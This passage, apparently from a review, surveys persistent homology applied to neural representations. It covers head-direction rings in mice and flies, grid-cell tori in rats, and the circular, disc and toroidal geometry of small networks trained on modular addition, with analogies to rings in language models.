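The wandering was 20 to 50 times faster than in a simulated ring attractor where each cell had its own independent noise. In a ring of N cells, independent noise pushes activity in all N dimensions, so only about 1/N of its variance lies along the ring. The group concluded that most of the disturbance comes through the input that normally carries turning signals, since that input pushes activity along the ring.

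In non-REM sleep the long loop bar disappeared, although the cells still represented a direction. Their overall firing rate rose and fell, so the ring repeatedly shrank almost to a point and grew again. Together, the rings of different sizes form a cone, which has no hole. The angle around the cone still matched the direction given by decoders trained on waking data, except near the tip, where few cells were firing. A missing loop bar therefore does not rule out a circular variable. A weekday ring in a language model would also lose its loop if its radius shrank to zero in some prompts.

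Decoders trained on waking data projected the cone of non-REM activity onto a single ring, which misleadingly made the activity look like mostly random drift. On the full cone, the group found periods of slow drift alternating with coherent sweeps about eight times as fast as waking movements.

These results support an attractor somewhere in the mouse brain, but not necessarily in the thalamus. The Austin group could not tell whether the thalamus maintains the ring by itself. *Sharp waves of the head-direction system* (Viejo, 2024) describes the lateral mammillary nucleus, an earlier stage of the circuit, as the believed site of the attractor. If the attractor is there, the ring in the thalamus could be a copy of the one in that nucleus.

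### Finding the angle before its meaning

The Austin group used homology to identify the shape and a separate curve fit to get the angle. *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction* (Rybakken, Baas and Dunn, 2017) derived the angle directly from the loop. It used the same mouse recordings and included cells from the postsubiculum as well as the thalamus.

They smoothed each cell's firing over time, kept six principal components and reduced the resulting point cloud to 100 representative points. They then used persistent cohomology to find the longest-lived loop and its circular coordinate. To correct for uneven sampling, they gave more weight to edges shared by many of the shortest routes around the loop.

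The first pass used heavy smoothing, which hides fast rhythms in the firing. Rybakken and colleagues then measured how much information each cell's firing carried about the new angle, dropped the uninformative cells and repeated the analysis with a quarter of the smoothing. They thus used the loop to select the relevant cells, without any record of what the mouse was doing. They compared the angle with the tracked heading only at the end, and the two agreed well.

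In one recording, there were 90 episodes, lasting two seconds on average, in which the decoded angle explained the firing clearly better than the tracked heading did. The decoded angle deviated clockwise from the tracked heading in some parts of the box and counterclockwise in others, so random drift cannot fully explain the difference. Rybakken and colleagues suggest that the surroundings may distort the internal compass, or that the cells follow something close to head direction, such as gaze or attention. Tracking errors may also contribute. Even in this well-studied case, "head direction" may be only an approximate name for the variable the ring represents.

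They next subtracted the firing predicted by the angle and searched the remaining activity for another loop. They found none, but one direction varied more than in shuffled data and correlated with the mouse's running speed. Cohomology could not detect speed, which has no hole, so they found it by analyzing variance. The Austin group found no extra structure in the thalamus of awake mice, which suggests that the speed signal came from the postsubiculum.

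In some of the seven mice, the true loop was hard to separate from noise in the barcode. Both analyses used the same recordings, so their agreement is not an independent replication. Grande and Meilă provide a partial replication with different recordings from the mouse postsubiculum. When they included the tracked heading among CIRCOL's candidate angles, it went around the detected loop once, as it should. But they had chosen cells already known to be tuned to heading, which made their test easier than starting with every recorded cell.

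### Moving the bump in a fly

None of the mouse experiments changed the ring directly. This is possible in fruit flies because their compass neurons are physically arranged in a ring, in a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. Researchers can see the bump of activity under a microscope, so they don't need topological analysis.

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (Kim, Rouault and colleagues, 2017), tethered flies flew inside a display that rotated as they tried to turn. Their compass neurons carried one protein that glows when a cell is active and another that makes the cell fire when illuminated. The bump of activity in these neurons followed the fly's heading relative to the display and remained when the display went dark.

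The researchers then used a laser to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring. A new bump formed there, and the old one faded. After they switched off the laser, the new bump settled to a natural size and stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. If the compass neurons merely copied their heading from another circuit, the original bump should have returned. Kim and colleagues concluded that these neurons are part of the circuit that stores the heading.

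Further tests narrowed down how the circuit works. When the experimenters illuminated two spots at once, enough laser power at one always suppressed the bump at the other, as expected if the neurons inhibit one another. In darkness, the artificial bump moved gradually through neighbouring positions, whereas in a simple network where the strongest neuron wins, it could have vanished and reappeared far away. Moving the bump by 180° took about the same laser power as moving it by 90°, which fits a model with short-range excitation and uniform inhibition better than one with broad, cosine-shaped connections.

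Like steering in a language model, the experiment imposes a new position on the ring from outside. The circuit maintained the imposed heading, but the artificial bump did not significantly disturb the fly's behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the fly acts on that heading. The bump also mostly failed to follow the fly's turns in darkness, possibly because the restraint removed the normal sensation of turning. In walking flies it does follow them, and *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* traces this to a second group of neurons that carries turning signals.

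In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Vivek Jayaraman, who led the work with Shaul Druckmann, called the fly circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have" of a ring attractor. Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023) found a similar bump of activity in the zebrafish hindbrain, which they describe in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*. The bump rotates when the fish turns and otherwise stays still for many seconds. No one had measured the corresponding connections in mammals when *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* appeared, so the case for a mammalian ring attractor rests mainly on neural activity.

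### How many cells and how much noise

In the simulations by Kang and colleagues, head-direction cells produced one long loop bar and no long cavity bar, as expected for a ring. They varied the number of cells and the noise only for grid cells, whose activity forms a torus. About 20 noise-free grid cells were enough to find the torus reliably. With random spiking as variable as in mammalian cortex, it took about 80, and Kang and colleagues warn that real recordings may require substantially more.

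A ring should need fewer cells, because it has one angle to cover and a torus has two. The mouse recordings agree with this, since the sessions that the Austin group could decode well had between 9 and 50 cells. A simple calculation also shows why a handful is risky. Suppose that N cells have random preferred directions and each is silent for half of all headings, as in the simulations. The chance that some heading leaves every cell silent is

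N / 2^(N−1),

which is 31% for five cells and 2% for ten. Headings within such a gap all look the same to a decoder.

Extra head-direction cells also make the ring easier to detect in noise, because each cell carries information about the angle. If the number of tuned cells doubles, squared distances across the ring double too, but the random variation in those distances grows by a factor of only about 1.4. In the tests by Damrich and colleagues, extra dimensions hid the loop because they contained only noise. The number of coordinates that carry the angle therefore matters more than the total number of coordinates.

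Kang and colleagues could still detect the torus after adding untuned cells, as long as there were fewer than twice as many untuned cells as grid cells. They could also detect it when each coordinate was a random weighted sum of many cells, which is encouraging for language models, where individual coordinates have no special role. But when a dataset combined head-direction cells with a much larger number of grid cells, the barcode showed only the torus, so a large structure can hide a smaller ring.

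### What made this case favourable

Researchers already suspected which variable the ring represented and had recorded that variable with a camera. Without the recording, Rybakken and colleagues would still have found a circular coordinate, but would have had to guess its meaning from how it changed over time.

The mice also turned through every heading many times. A 31-minute session divided into one-second intervals gives about 1,860 points, or about five per degree if they are spread evenly. Whenever a mouse turned, the activity passed through the headings in between, so a fitted curve had no gaps to fill, whereas a ring of weekdays may have gaps between the days.

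Finally, the recordings had at most a few dozen useful dimensions. The mouse's behaviour varied in at least five ways, including its position and speed, but the thalamic cells encoded almost nothing except its heading. A language model's activation at the word "Monday" has many more dimensions and is less specialized.

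## The grid-cell torus

Grid cells encode an animal's position, much as head-direction cells encode the direction it faces. Each grid cell fires at many places on the floor, which together form a hexagonal lattice. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group in Trondheim first described the cells in 2005, in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats. Theorists expected the joint activity of such cells to lie on a torus, and a 2022 analysis using persistent cohomology confirmed this. Researchers still disagree about what the torus reveals about the wiring between the cells.

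### From hexagons to a torus

Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation, but each is shifted by a different amount. If g(x − sᵢ) is the firing rate of cell i when the animal is at position x, where sᵢ is the shift of that cell's lattice, the activity of N cells is the point

(g(x − s₁), g(x − s₂), …, g(x − s_N)).

When the animal walks one lattice step, every firing rate returns to its starting value. The activity therefore depends only on where the animal is within one repeating tile, which we can draw as a rhombus with a 60° corner. Matching points on opposite edges of the tile produce the same activity, so joining both pairs of edges turns the rhombus into a torus. The floor is a flat sheet with no loops (Betti numbers (1,0,0)), so the loops in the torus come from the repeating firing pattern and not from the shape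 of the room.

A standard idealization, which *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) uses, treats the firing of a grid cell as the sum of three plane waves across the floor. Let φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be the phases of the waves at the animal's position. Each cell's rate is then a constant plus a weighted sum of six numbers:

(cos φ₁, sin φ₁, cos φ₂, sin φ₂, cos φ₃, sin φ₃).

The waves run at 120° to one another, so their phases always sum to zero and only two of the phases can vary independently. The result is a torus that spans six dimensions, two more than a torus in its simplest form.

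*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect a torus. An animal can update its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Walking east and then north must lead to the same place as walking north and then east. Firing rates are also bounded, and the activity should have no edge where it gets stuck. A theorem about continuous groups shows that the torus is the only two-dimensional shape that meets all these conditions. But a torus does not guarantee hexagonal firing patterns. In a simulated network that Xu and colleagues built around a torus, the patterns were diffuse when the torus was small, hexagonal when it was of intermediate size, and nearly square when it was large.

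Because of this repetition, a single module responds identically at places one lattice step apart, so its activity at one moment can't distinguish them. In *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces*, Yao and Yoon (2025) nevertheless reconstructed short stretches of an animal's path from one module without any position data. They extracted the two angles of the torus and followed them continuously, counting each full turn as a step into the next tile.

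### Recording enough cells

Finding a torus takes more cells than finding the head-direction ring. Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 units (spike trains that software attributes to single cells) from three rats using Neuropixels, silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites. They identified six grid modules: R1, R2 and R3 in one rat, Q1 and Q2 in another, and S1 in the third. They recorded between 66 and 189 grid cells in each module. The main analysis left out grid cells that also responded to head direction, because that would add a third angle.

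In Norwegian SciTech News' *We move along the surface of a doughnut* (2022), Richard Gardner said the question was whether the hexagonal pattern is an inevitable product of experience in space or arises from the design of the network. The experiment therefore had three settings: a square arena 1.5 metres wide where the rats foraged, a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel where they ran, and a box with high, opaque walls where they slept.

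In the arena, all six modules had the barcode of a torus and passed the shuffle test. The two loops gave a pair of angles for each moment of the recording. Across the floor, the angles increased along directions 60° apart, as a hexagonal lattice requires. Most cells fired in a single patch of the torus, although each had many firing fields on the floor.

### Position on the torus and position in the room

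On the wagon-wheel track, the lattices of individual cells became distorted, but the torus remained. Gardner and colleagues compared the position of each cell's patch on the torus between the arena and the track. The average distance was 31.5°, compared with 135.8° after they shuffled the cells. The largest possible distance is about 255°. Part of the 31.5° came from matching two separately computed sets of angles, and the distance fell to 16.0° when they used a single set for both environments. The distortions therefore seem to arise in the mapping between the room and the torus, while the relations between cells stay fixed.

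Position on the torus also predicted a cell's firing better than position in the room did for most modules. Each spike carried more information about position on the torus in five of six modules in the arena and four of six on the track. A statistical model based on torus position fit held-out data better for all six modules in the arena and for all but S1 on the track.

In the comparison for the head-direction ring, the fitted angle came partly from the spikes it was used to explain. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the cell under test when they computed the torus position, and by using angles fitted in the other environment. They also added noise to the torus position to match the error in the camera tracking. An advantage that remains after these precautions suggests that the module follows an internal estimate of location, which can differ from the animal's true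 location.

Experiments in mice provide further evidence for that separation. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports tori in the grid-cell activity of head-fixed mice that ran on a wheel while watching a virtual track. The mice could move only forwards or backwards, yet the activity still covered a two-dimensional surface. Changing the display's contrast, or how far the scene moved per step, changed how the torus lined up with the track.

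### The torus during sleep

Gardner and colleagues found toroidal barcodes in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. A sleeping rat stays in one place and sees nothing, so its surroundings cannot guide the activity around the torus. The cells also kept their relative positions. Their patches lay on average 31.5° from their waking positions in REM sleep and 29.8° in slow-wave sleep, compared with about 136° for shuffled cells.

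The head-direction ring, by contrast, lost its loop bar in non-REM sleep, when overall firing repeatedly collapsed. Part of the difference is probably that the grid-cell analysis used only the 15,000 most active moments of each recording, which excluded the near-silent ones.

Module R1 had a torus in REM sleep but apparently not in slow-wave sleep. The researchers sorted its grid cells by spike timing into three classes: bursty, non-bursty and theta-modulated. Theta-modulated cells fire in step with theta, a rhythm of about eight cycles per second. In slow-wave sleep, all 111 R1 cells together gave no toroidal barcode, but the 69 bursty cells alone gave one, so mixing the classes had hidden the torus. The researchers then used the bursty cells to locate the activity on the torus and found that cells in the other two classes also had preferred positions there. When they analyzed theta-modulated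 cells from R1 and S1 separately, they found a ring that matched head direction.

Module S1 had no long bars for loops or cavities in either stage of sleep. Gardner and colleagues suggest that its 72 cells were too few. Cell count cannot be the whole explanation, because Q2 had a torus in both stages with only 65 cells. S1's lattice spacing was also much smaller than Q2's, at 59 cm compared with 99 cm. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that, in waking data from the same rats, modules with a smaller spacing needed more cells before a torus became clear.

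### A stricter test than the barcode

*Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) points out that a sphere with two circles attached has the same Betti numbers as a torus, (1,2,1), so these numbers do not prove that a shape is a torus. The paper instead uses the cup product, an operation in cohomology that combines two loops into a two-dimensional feature. On a torus, the two angles together sweep out the surface, so the product of the loops corresponds to the cavity. The product is zero for the sphere with circles because neither circle runs along the sphere's surface.

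They applied this test to all 27 original recordings, counting each combination of module, session and behaviour as one recording. The table groups the results by behaviour.

| Behaviour | Recordings | Torus by barcode, Gardner and colleagues | Torus by cup product, Ivshina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Wagon-wheel track | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| REM sleep | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 6 | 4 | 3 |

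In two recordings that failed only the stricter test, the cavity opened after the longest loop had closed, so no single scale had all the features of a torus. One was the second arena session of R3, in which di Sarra and colleagues noticed a third long loop bar. The other failures are harder to interpret. Ivshina and colleagues mention noisy barcodes, small or mixed groups of cells, and their own reduction of each recording to 500 points.

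Where the cup product is inconclusive, the decoded angles help distinguish a torus from a sphere with two circles attached. On the sphere with circles, only one angle could change at a time, but the decoded angles changed together as the rats crossed the floor. The torus is therefore well established for the arena recordings. For sleep, the evidence comes more from cells keeping their relative positions than from the barcodes.

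### From a lasting torus to an attractor

An attractor model of grid cells extends the ring attractor from one angle to two. The cells behave as if they lay on a sheet with its opposite edges joined to form a torus, and movement signals push a single bump of activity across it. The connections between cells keep the activity on the torus regardless of sensory input.

A feedforward model needs no connections between grid cells. Each cell builds its firing pattern from its inputs, which may include place cells (neurons in the hippocampus that typically fire at one location in a room). If the grid cells' firing lattices all have the same spacing and orientation, the cells' joint activity in that room also forms a torus. A toroidal barcode from one room therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

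Gardner and colleagues base their inference on the stable relations between grid cells, which stayed the same across environments and between waking and sleep. The correlations between place cells change under these conditions, so the relations between grid cells should change too if grid cells took their pattern directly from place cells. In the researchers' view, only the attractor model predicts this stability, although they accept that feedforward mechanisms may operate alongside it.

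This argument has a gap because the grid cells could inherit stable relations from another region that contains the attractor, just as the thalamus may copy its head-direction ring from an earlier stage of the circuit. The researchers also didn't push the activity to a new position to see whether it stayed there, as Kim and colleagues did with the fly's compass.

### Oscillations and the timing of spikes

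A reanalysis of the arena recordings by di Sarra and colleagues is the strongest challenge to the attractor account. They scored each barcode from 0 to 1 by its similarity to an ideal barcode with exactly two long loop bars and one long cavity bar, then shifted every spike by a random amount. In R3, shifts with a standard deviation of 125 milliseconds only lowered the loop score from 0.79 to 0.73. The torus disappeared when the shifts exceeded a critical size, which ranged from 103 to 484 milliseconds across the modules.

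The hexagonal maps of single cells barely changed over the same range, because a rat does not travel far in so short a time. The critical shift for R2 was about 0.29 seconds. At that rat's average speed of 16 cm per second, it would travel about 5 cm in that time, while the lattice spacing was 85 cm. A torus in the moment-to-moment activity therefore depends on cells firing in coordination, not only on good maps of single cells.

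The critical shifts are close to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta at about 125 milliseconds and eta at about 250. To test whether rhythms matter, di Sarra and colleagues simulated 75 unconnected grid cells, which had hexagonal maps and fired at random around their expected rates. Without a shared rhythm, the barcodes usually looked unlike those from recorded cells. Even when two long loop bars and a long cavity bar appeared, the cavity opened only as the loops closed. When a rhythm raised and lowered all the firing rates together, the barcodes resembled those from recorded cells, even with the firing fields displaced by a tenth of the lattice spacing.

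The choice of the most active moments is part of the explanation. When cells share a rhythm, these moments fall at its peaks, when many cells fire together and the pattern across them is clear. In the simulation without a rhythm, they are moments when cells happened to fire more than expected, so selecting them selects noise. When di Sarra and colleagues picked moments at random instead, the torus became much weaker in the real data and in the rhythmic simulation, but clearer in the simulation without a rhythm. Routine data reduction can therefore determine whether a shape appears.

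di Sarra and colleagues think their results fit feedforward models better than path integration by an attractor. They do show that a torus in one arena needs no connections between grid cells. They are less of a threat to the argument from persistence, because the study covers only the open arena. The simulated cells take their rates from the rat's position, so they would have no path to follow in a sleeping rat. Evidence for specific rhythms is also thin. Modules with more eta relative to theta tolerated larger shifts, but this comparison involved only six recordings, and the ratio explained between 27% and 55% of the variation.

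### Tori in newborn rats

*Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues, 2026) reports tori in rat pups only ten days old, whose eyes and ears had not opened and which could not yet walk properly. If grid cells learned the torus by exploring, animals this young should not have one. Rings appeared by day nine. According to an abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the pups were asleep during these recordings, which captured up to about 1,000 units at once. Several tori were present from the beginning, and they appeared as inhibition in the network increased.

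The pups began to explore at 15 or 16 days. Their internal maps then gradually lined up with landmarks, and stable firing fields had developed by three weeks of age. Gardner and colleagues had earlier acknowledged that feedforward mechanisms might develop before the connections between grid cells mature. The new recordings are evidence against any version of this account in which grid cells acquire the torus from spatial experience, but they do not show which connections produce it.

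Developmental data also limit the role of theta. *Dynamics of ring and torus manifolds in development* (Guardamagna, 2026) reports that the toroidal groups of cells began to follow the theta rhythm only around day 14, four days after the tori appeared. Slower rhythms could still contribute, since a single rhythm of almost any frequency produced a torus in the simulations by di Sarra and colleagues.

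### One torus from several kinds of wiring

Connections between grid cells could maintain the torus without being arranged as a torus. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024) simulated 100 grid cells that learned their firing patterns from place-like inputs. The cells also had fixed connections to one another, arranged as a torus, a ring or an open stripe. All three arrangements produced similar hexagonal maps with a common orientation. The cells' joint activity had the Betti numbers of a torus in 82 of 100 runs with ring connections and in 76 of 100 with toroidal connections.

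Without these connections, the lattices did not line up and no torus formed. Di Sarra and colleagues did get a torus from unconnected cells, but they had given every cell the same lattice spacing and orientation at the start. The torus depends on aligned lattices, so the two results are compatible. In a real brain, connections between grid cells or a common input could align the lattices.

Benas and colleagues recovered traces of the wiring by treating each cell's entire map as a point, so that cells with similar maps lay close together. The usual method treats the activity of all the cells at one location as a point. With ring wiring, 86% of runs had the Betti numbers of a ring, and with stripe wiring, 97% had those of a shape without holes. With toroidal wiring, 96% of runs had two loops, but the cavity was visible in only 27%, probably because 100 cells give too few points. The same comparison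 could be tried on recorded cells, but so far it has been tested only on simulated data, where the wiring was known.

### A protocol for finding a torus

The grid-cell analysis combined six steps, and later searches for curved shapes can be compared with it step by step.

1. Select the cells. Gardner and colleagues analyzed one module at a time and removed cells that also responded to head direction. When di Sarra and colleagues put those cells back into one recording of R1, the loop score fell from 0.75 to about 0.25. The selection relied on maps of the rats' positions, so the search was not free of labels.

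2. Smooth the activity and choose the moments. The team blurred each spike over about 50 milliseconds (25 in slow-wave sleep), dropped waking moments when the rat was nearly still, and kept the 15,000 most active of those left.

3. Reduce the dimensions and the number of points. They put all cells on a common scale and kept six principal components, since later components had little relation to position. They then picked 1,200 points from the densest parts of the cloud and measured distance by how strongly points shared neighbours.

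4. Compare the barcode with shuffled data. Every shuffled copy went through the same smoothing, selection and reduction as the real recording, so a shape created by those steps alone should have appeared in the copies too.

5. Decode the angles and test them on something else. Gardner and colleagues checked that cells fired in single patches of the torus, and that the angles predicted the firing of a cell left out of the calculation.

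6. Repeat the analysis in a second condition. The same cells should keep their relative positions on the torus, as they did on the track and during sleep. For a ring of weekdays in a language model, a comparable test would fit the ring on one kind of prompt and check whether each day keeps its place on another.

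## Rings and tori in small networks trained on modular addition

Small networks trained on modular addition can be used to test persistent homology against a known answer. Such a network learns to compute a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Researchers can work out its method from the weights and compare it with the shapes that persistent homology finds. Because there are only p² possible inputs, they can record the network's response to every one.

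In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs for p = 113. The network soon memorized its training pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them to answer the rest correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

### Numbers on several circles

The network first converts each number into a vector, called its embedding. After training, the embeddings place the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a has the angle

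2πka/p.

With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers are in order around the circle, like the days on the ideal weekday ring. With k = 2, each step from a to a + 1 covers two-sevenths of a turn, so the order becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves three distinct circles for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Its performance fell to chance when they removed these five and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

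### The clock: adding angles

The clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles. To compute 5 + 4 mod 7 on the circle with k = 1, where each step is about 51.4°, it adds the angle of 5 (257.1°) to the angle of 4 (205.7°). The sum is about 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of the correct answer, 2.

The network stores coordinates, not angles, so it has to multiply cosines and sines:

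cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Here 5 is at (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 is at (−0.901, −0.434). The first formula gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which are the coordinates of 2.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, or logit, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

In the example, 2 scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. For p = 113, a single circle would give the nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998, too close to 1 for a reliable choice. Adding the scores from several frequencies solves this, because all the waves peak together only at the correct answer. With all three circles for p = 7, the correct answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves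 that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of p, and trained networks followed this pattern.

### The pizza: averaging vectors

Multiplication is hard for most parts of a network, but attention can do it because the weight it gives one token depends on the others. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, using p = 59. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings, but this network also arranged the numbers on circles and solved the task.

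The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two input vectors. For 5 and 4 mod 7, the midpoint lies 0.90 from the centre at 231.4°, halfway between the two input angles. Doubling this angle gives 462.9°, the sum of the two input angles, which is equivalent to 102.9°. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which have the same sum mod 7, lies on the opposite side of the centre at 51.4°, and doubling that angle also gives 102.9°. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

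The network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Its neurons are ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so two of them can compute an absolute value.

The pizza has trouble with numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The pair 3 and 6 also sums to 2 mod 7, but its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where the slices are narrow. The pizza's score has an extra factor that captures this:

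|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Using several circles helps here too, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the standard transformer reached 100%.

The scores also suggested that the networks used two mechanisms. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. When Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as the share of standard attention increased.

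Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings by a strict criterion. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### The shape each method predicts

Let θa and θb be the angles of the two inputs at one frequency. The two algorithms would produce different shapes in the values that enter the first layer of neurons, and a network that keeps θa and θb separate would produce a third shape.

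| Quantity represented | Coordinates | Shape | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the sum (clock) | (cos(θa + θb), sin(θa + θb)) | Circle | (1,1,0) |
| Sum of the two vectors (pizza) | (cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb) | Disc | (1,0,0) |
| Both angles separately | (cos θa, sin θa, cos θb, sin θb) | Torus | (1,2,1) |

The Betti numbers, which count components, loops and cavities, differ in every row. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test whether the clock and the pizza are really different. It studies the two transformer designs and two simpler networks without attention. Of the simpler networks, MLP-Add adds the embeddings before passing them to the neurons, and MLP-Concat places them side by side.

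### Grouping neurons by frequency

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analyzed preactivations, the weighted sums that neurons compute before the ReLU. With 59 numbers there are 3,481 input pairs, so each neuron has a 59 × 59 table of preactivations. They used a two-dimensional Fourier transform to split each table into waves, then grouped the neurons by their strongest frequency. Within a group, each input pair is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' preactivations, and they applied persistent homology to the 3,481 points. They repeated the analysis at each layer and for the part of the output scores that came from each frequency.

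This procedure resembles sorting grid cells into modules before looking for a torus. It works because most first-layer neurons are close to the form

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If the two phases are equal, this expands to

(cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ.

Every neuron in the group is then a weighted sum of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the disc. If the phases vary independently, the group needs all four coordinates of the torus. These neurons cannot produce the clock's circle, because they do not multiply a term in a by a term in b.

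He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why a neuron usually settles on one frequency. In their two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one with the best combination of initial strength and phase alignment wins. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives a case where a single-neuron network does not settle on one frequency.

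### Betti numbers layer by layer

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed Betti numbers for 100 networks of each design at each of three depths. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and MLP-Add mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, while MLP-Concat had those of a torus. From the second layer on, the transformers and MLP-Add had the Betti numbers of either a disc or a circle, while MLP-Concat went straight from a torus to a circle. The output scores should form a circle in every design, since the answer depends only on the sum.

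Some output scores nevertheless had the Betti numbers of a disc. In every case the researchers checked by hand, there was a hole too small for persistent homology to detect. The pizza formula can produce such a hole. For 59 numbers, the extra factor falls as low as 0.027, so an ideal pizza's output is a ring with an inner radius of 0.027 and an outer radius of 1. Neighbouring points on the outer edge are 0.11 apart, about twice the width of the hole.

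A disc is also harder to establish than a circle or torus, because a shapeless cloud has the same Betti numbers, (1,0,0). The case for discs in the first layer therefore rests on other measurements. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the clock and the pizza, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a frequency group. In MLP-Concat, four components explained about 25% each, as a torus in its simplest form requires.

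The phases are further evidence. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly to a pair with a = b. Across 703 one-layer networks of each design, the strongest responses in both transformers clustered near such pairs. The two transformers were at least five times closer to each other than either was to MLP-Concat, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

### Whether the clock and the pizza differ

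Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both transformers use the same algorithm, which adds the vectors to form a disc and then turns the disc into a circle. They treat MLP-Concat as a variant, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc. On this account, these networks do not naturally learn the clock that Zhong and colleagues described, in which a circle is already present after attention.

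The evidence for a disc in the first layer is strong, but the two transformer designs differ in some ways. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in the two inputs. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated this measurement on every combination of inputs and candidate answer, the designs still differed clearly on average, although some individual networks overlapped. They also found a few first-layer neurons in the standard transformer that respond partly to the angle of the sum, as the clock algorithm predicts.

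The original clock network does not look like a pure pizza either. Nanda and colleagues measured its activations after the ReLU and found that waves in a + b explained 93–98% of the variance along the directions that the output uses. The figure would be 81% for an ideal pizza, because its signal also varies with a − b. So standard attention probably adds some multiplication to a calculation that is mostly vector addition. Betti numbers can't be used to measure how much, since they are the same for a thin ring and a thick one.

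The older description remains in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still attributes the standard transformer's solution to the clock algorithm.

### Homology without isolated neurons

Grouping neurons by frequency matters because two numbers can be close on one circle and far apart on another. In the network with p = 113, the numbers 0 and 8 are neighbours on the circle with k = 14 but almost a third of a turn apart on the circle with k = 52. A distance computed from all the neurons mixes the distances on the different circles.

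Some of the structure can remain detectable when the frequencies are mixed. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) applied persistent homology to whole embedding matrices without separating the frequencies. In transformers with p = 197, the longest loop bar grew from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalized. When they shuffled at least 20% of the training labels, the transformers failed to generalize and the link between loops and accuracy largely disappeared.

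A network can produce one dominant loop whether it uses one circle or several. All the circles represent the same number, so their angles change together and trace a single closed curve, as in the earlier example with b = 2a. Tang and colleagues say that homology summarizes the geometry but does not explain the mechanism. In the transformers, the topology changed about 1,000 training steps after the accuracy did, so it gave no early warning. No dominant loop appeared in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits.

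The scale of the activations can also affect whether a trend appears. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly wrong ones. For handwritten digits, loop persistence in the raw activations eventually became higher with the wrong labels and stayed higher, but this lasting difference disappeared when the researchers rescaled each set of activations to a common size. They point out that multiplying every activation by a constant scales the length of every bar by the same factor without changing the shape. Tang and colleagues had normalized their point clouds first.

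### Conditions that language models lack

The clearest results on modular addition depended on isolating the relevant neurons and recording their activations on every input. Isolating the neurons required prior knowledge of the task, because a Fourier transform separates them only if the numbers are in the right order.

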